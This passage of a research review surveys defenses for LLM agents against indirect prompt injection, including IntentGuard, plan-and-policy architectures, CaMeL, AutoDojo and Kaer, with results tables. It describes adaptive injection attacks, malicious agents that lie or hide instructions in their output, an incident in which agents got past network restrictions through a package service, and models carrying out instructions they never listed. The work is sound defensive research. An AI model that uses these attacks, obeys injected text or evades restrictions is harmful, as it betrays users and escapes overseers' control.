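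IntentGuard can then either ask the user for confirmation or cover up the suspicious text and run the model again. The model is allowed to recognize the attacker's request as an instruction because a separate step decides what happens next. Xiang also calls for this separation in his published views on agents. Some legitimate tasks, such as completing a to-do list in an email, require an agent to follow instructions in outside data, so the user has to mark that data as trusted.

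### Tests against adaptive attackers

The tests used two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B, and two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated settings such as banking and travel, with 629 attack cases, and the version of Mind2Web used has 440 tasks on websites. In the strongest attack, PAIR, another LLM read the target model's reasoning and kept rewriting the injection to make the model carry out the malicious instruction without ever listing it. The table shows results without and with IntentGuard, which covered up suspicious text and reran the model.

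| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under PAIR | PAIR attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 77.3% → 77.3% | 46.4% → 68.7% | 72.3% → 9.2% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20B | 64.9% → 64.9% | 38.9% → 64.3% | 73.1% → 10.4% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | 84.0% → 81.0% | 0% → 69.5% | 100% → 8.5% |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20B | 74.0% → 74.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 72.6% → 10.9% |

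IntentGuard raised no false alarms in the tests without attacks. Three other types of attack, including two that searched automatically for effective wording, succeeded 3.9% to 6.4% of the time. PromptArmor, an earlier defense that asks an LLM to look for injections, stopped few PAIR attacks, which still succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

This evidence is empirical, unlike RobustRAG's certificates, so a better attacker might succeed more often. The authors expect adaptive attacks to be difficult for a plausible but unproven reason: an attacker usually has to add instructions to get around the defense, and the model should list those too.

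IntentGuard also depends on the model faithfully listing the instructions it intends to follow. When the authors compared these lists with what Qwen3-32B did on AgentDojo under the PAIR attack, the two agreed for 83.8% of the instructions. Another 5.3% were listed but did not take effect, which the authors attribute to failed attempts to use a tool. The model carried out the remaining 10.9% without listing them. These made up more than a third of all the instructions it carried out, and IntentGuard cannot trace unlisted instructions. The authors suggest training models to report their intentions more faithfully, or reading those intentions from the model's internal activity.

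## Xiang's published views on securing AI agents

The March 2026 position paper *Architecting Secure AI Agents* extends IntentGuard's separate decision step to the whole agent. Xiang and colleagues favor system-level defenses, which control what information reaches the LLM and which actions it may take. Model-level defenses instead try to make the LLM better at resisting or detecting malicious instructions. The paper concerns fully autonomous, general-purpose agents and presents arguments and examples but no experiments.

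### Plans, policies and the loop

A plan describes how the agent could complete a task, and a policy specifies what the agent may do along the way. The paper writes one step of a plan as

e = (a, I, O)

where a is an action, such as reading an email, I is its input and O is its output. A plan is a sequence of these steps. A policy is a function π that takes a step and the history so far, and π(e) = 1 means that the agent may take the step.

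For the earlier request to summarize Alice's latest email and draft a reply, the plan is to fetch the email, summarize it and write a draft. A suitable policy might let the agent read Alice's messages and save drafts, but not search the rest of the inbox or send anything.

In the proposed design, an LLM called the orchestrator writes the plan and the policy from the user's request. An approver, typically another LLM, reviews both and can ask the user about anything unclear. The executor, also typically an LLM, turns the next step into a concrete action, which a policy enforcer allows or blocks. If the attacker's message leads the executor to propose a search for bank statements, the enforcer blocks the search and returns a refusal to the executor. If the enforcer allows an action, the outside service carries it out and returns a response. The executor passes the response or refusal to the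 orchestrator, which may revise the plan and policy before the next round.

Several earlier defenses contain parts of this loop. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and others introduced in 2025, one LLM writes the entire plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. A second LLM, with no access to tools, extracts information from that data. An interpreter runs the plan, which never changes, and enforces the policies. Progent, also from 2025, updates its policy during a task, but the LLM that makes the updates reads unfiltered outside text, so an attacker can target it.

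### Why plans and policies have to change

Suppose a user asks an agent to get last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. The agent's plan uses a web address that the service has retired, so the request returns an error. A useful agent would check the current documentation, switch to the new address and adjust how it reads the results. An agent with a fixed plan may repeat the failed request and never finish.

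A fixed plan can include branches for foreseen errors, but nobody can foresee every error. In debugging, for example, each failed test determines where to look next. If outside data decides which branch the agent takes, an attacker may also be able to choose the branch.

Policies raise the same difficulty. A developer might ask an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing, and the agent may discover that the evidence is in a log file the original policy did not cover. The agent cannot tell which other files it needs until it has read the log.

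Xiang and colleagues also criticize a fixed rule that CaMeL applies to money transfers in AgentDojo. Roughly, the rule allows a transfer only if the recipient's details come from the user and the recipient is allowed to see all the details of the transfer. If a user writes "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com", the payment details may be in the invoice, so the rule blocks a legitimate payment. If the user instead asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet, the agent may look up the price online, where an attacker can plant text that makes the agent choose a larger amount. The rule still permits this transfer because the recipient is Joe.

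If the system also required the amount to come from the user, it would stop this attack but block the legitimate repayment too, because the user never stated a price. The system needs a way to judge whether the amount is reasonable for that bouquet.

### Limiting what a model sees and decides

Ordinary code can enforce rules such as "never write outside this folder", but it cannot easily determine whether a new billing address serves the user's task or adds a risky source of data. Xiang and colleagues compare the problem to distinguishing cats from dogs, which is hard to do with handwritten rules about pixels.

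They would therefore use an LLM or another learned model for some security decisions, even though attackers can manipulate such models too. To limit that risk, they would restrict both the model's input and its task. The model would see a structured record of the task and a proposed change, such as replacing the old billing address with the new one, but no web pages or emails. It would decide only whether the task justifies the change. Researchers could then make models robust for that narrow job instead of for every task and every possible text.

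One of the paper's two proposals builds on IntentGuard's list of the instructions that the model intends to follow. The system can block listed instructions that come from outside data, or ask the user about each one. It can also have the model predict, before opening a source, whether that source should contain instructions, as a software library's "get started" page probably should. The system can then reject instructions from sources that should not contain any. An LLM judge can also compare a new instruction with the structured record of the task.

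Xiang and colleagues expect it to be easier to train a model to list its instructions faithfully than to ignore all malicious content. A separate decision also lets the system respond to the attack itself, whereas a model that ignores a malicious instruction may keep trusting the rest of the document, which is often unwise.

The other proposal has an LLM write a small checking program for each response from outside. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the revenue cell of the right table, so an instruction hidden in a paragraph would have no effect. The check would still accept a false number in the correct cell. The LLM must also guess the page's layout or learn something about it before writing the program.

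### Questions for the user

Some requests are ambiguous even to a perfect model. If a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, only the user knows whether "urgent" means, for example, having a deadline in the next 24 hours or having a particular label.

In another example, a developer asks a coding agent to investigate a bug report and propose a fix. The report includes a command that supposedly reproduces the bug but would download and run an attacker's code. The command looks relevant, and human developers fall for the same trick. Whether to run unknown code in such a case depends on how much risk the developer or company accepts.

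Constant questions would defeat the purpose of an agent, so the paper suggests that the agent ask more at the start of a task and learn the user's preferences over time, as a new human assistant does. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, includes human error among its security principles, since even when asked, a user may approve a malicious action without understanding the request.

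### What the benchmarks miss

Defenses that lack parts of the proposed loop have scored well in tests, and Xiang and colleagues attribute these scores to the benchmarks. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan or policy, according to a count they cite, so keeping a fixed plan barely lowers the score. The benchmarks' attacks are mostly fixed texts that push the agent toward a tool unrelated to its task. A real attacker could instead misuse the tool the task requires, for example by changing a transfer from $100 to $1,000, and could keep rewriting the text until it worked.

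Xiang had also co-authored *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defenses. It introduced AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of task in which the agent must act on what it finds, for example by following a configuration file. None of the eight tested defenses combined high trustworthiness (security together with explainability), high utility and low latency. Defenses that control the agent's actions could triple its running costs or refuse so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks. Text filters were quicker, but sophisticated attacks got past them.

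*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added an adaptive attacker. Chaowei Xiao co-authored both this paper and the position paper. AutoDojo starts with known attack texts and ranks them by how many user tasks they hijack. An LLM uses the ranking to suggest why some texts failed, then writes a new one. The benchmark plants that text in data the agent will read, counts the successes and adds the result to the ranking. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the best new text.

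The table shows how often attacks succeeded against agents running GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

| Defense | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (system-level) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

AutoDojo's attacker does not know which defense is in place, so it is weaker than the adaptive attacker in Xiang's patch research. A better-informed attacker might do more damage. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in tasks completed when there was no attack. That drop could be larger on a benchmark where more tasks need a new plan.

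Attacks worked best when users let outside content determine the agent's actions, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded 54.2% of the time on such requests and 17.3% of the time when the user had specified everything. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of request, partly because they allowed only tools that read data on many open-ended requests. That restriction would presumably also stop an agent from carrying out a legitimate to-do list.

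### The case for a fixed plan

CaMeL's designers accept less flexibility in return for a stronger guarantee. Outside text can change the values the plan uses, but it cannot add actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), whose authors include some of the same researchers, extends the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An LLM writes one plan with loops and branches, which the system then carries out.

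Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that most web tasks do not need replanning. They examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and asked whether someone could write a complete program for each task before seeing any web content. They found that no task needed replanning. Ordinary code was enough for 81% of the tasks, and the other 19% also needed an LLM without tools to interpret text.

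They made these judgments by hand, without running an agent, and assumed that every website offers a complete and trustworthy programming interface. The actual interface of one WebArena forum supports only a third of the forum's 129 tasks. Piet and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed programs are brittle. If a user asks for "furnture", the program may search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop, whereas an ordinary agent would notice the mistake and try again.

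Piet and colleagues disagree with Xiang and colleagues partly about which tasks matter, since finding a product in an online shop is more predictable than debugging. Piet and colleagues also let an LLM write a new program after an unexpected failure, provided that the LLM sees only trusted information such as an error code. That could solve the billing example if the service's new documentation is trustworthy.

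Others who favor fixed plans disagree about whether to repair plans that fail. In *SPA* (2026), the planner runs once per request and receives no information about errors, so attackers cannot reach it through replanning. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, a web agent that also plans in advance. Its developers found that failing plans have to be repaired and that doing this securely is difficult.

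### Testing restricted replanning

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replans with very little outside information. An orchestrator assigns parts of a task to several agents, any of which may be malicious. An agent that fails must choose a reason, such as a missing input, from a fixed list, and the planner sees only that reason. The planner can then make only certain kinds of repair, and the new plan must satisfy the existing policies.

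The benchmark has 14 tasks that require replanning and 164 combinations of a task and an attack. These are the results with the model GPT-5.6 Sol:

| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, no defense | 91.4% | 35.0% |
| ControlValve, rules set in advance | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Kaer | 64.3% | 92.3% |

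The comparison between the last two rows supports restricting what a planner sees, but the restriction also kept Kaer from completing some tasks, because the fixed reasons could not include details such as where a file was. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kaer completed only 41.4% of the tasks, fewer than any other system in the test.

Attackers could also lie while keeping to the fixed list. If an agent falsely reported that it lacked a necessary ability, the planner would sometimes give the work to the agent the attacker wanted. This attack succeeded in 23% of trials with GPT-5.6 Sol.

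Many other successful attacks bypassed the planner. The malicious agent reported success and hid instructions in its output, and the next agent followed them. Mallick and colleagues added an LLM that checks each output. In tests where the malicious agent always reported success, this raised the share of attacks blocked from 86.6% to 96.8%. The checker reads untrusted text, which Xiang and colleagues would rather avoid. But it can only accept the output or choose a reason from the list, so an attacker who fools it gains no new way to influence the planner.

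### Can a restricted judge still be misled?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as untrusted and passing every action through a reference monitor, a predictable program that checks the action against a formally specified policy. It rejects LLM judges as the final authority. There is no precise specification of what an LLM judge will allow, so nobody can prove that it will enforce a policy consistently. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests agents by attacking them, reports that attackers routinely get around LLM judges, and it also recommends deterministic controls outside the model.

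Yet *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also says that policies must depend on the task and change as it unfolds. Turning a request in ordinary language into a formal policy, and verifying that the two match, is still an open problem. For example, a reference monitor could perfectly enforce a price limit for Joe's bouquet, but something would still have to choose the limit.

Deterministic controls can also leave gaps. The same paper discusses an incident at OpenAI in which agents bypassed network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. The restrictions blocked the agents' direct connections, but the service could make requests for them.

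A judge that receives only structured input can still make mistakes. If the proposed change is "install library X", a malicious library with a plausible name may look the same as a legitimate one. Hiding the web page from the judge removes the attacker's persuasive text, but it may also remove evidence that something is wrong.

Xiang argued in 2024 that defenses without proofs keep breaking, but in the position paper he and his colleagues accept that using a learned judge rules out a complete formal guarantee. They point out that human assistants also fall for phishing emails, though they seldom obey an obviously malicious instruction from a stranger. For general-purpose agents, they consider it realistic to make easy attacks fail and to make each successful attack require more effort and knowledge.

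How much protection this gives depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even the lowest rate is about one success in 200 attempts, which might deter someone who has to plant each attack by hand but not someone who can send thousands of emails.
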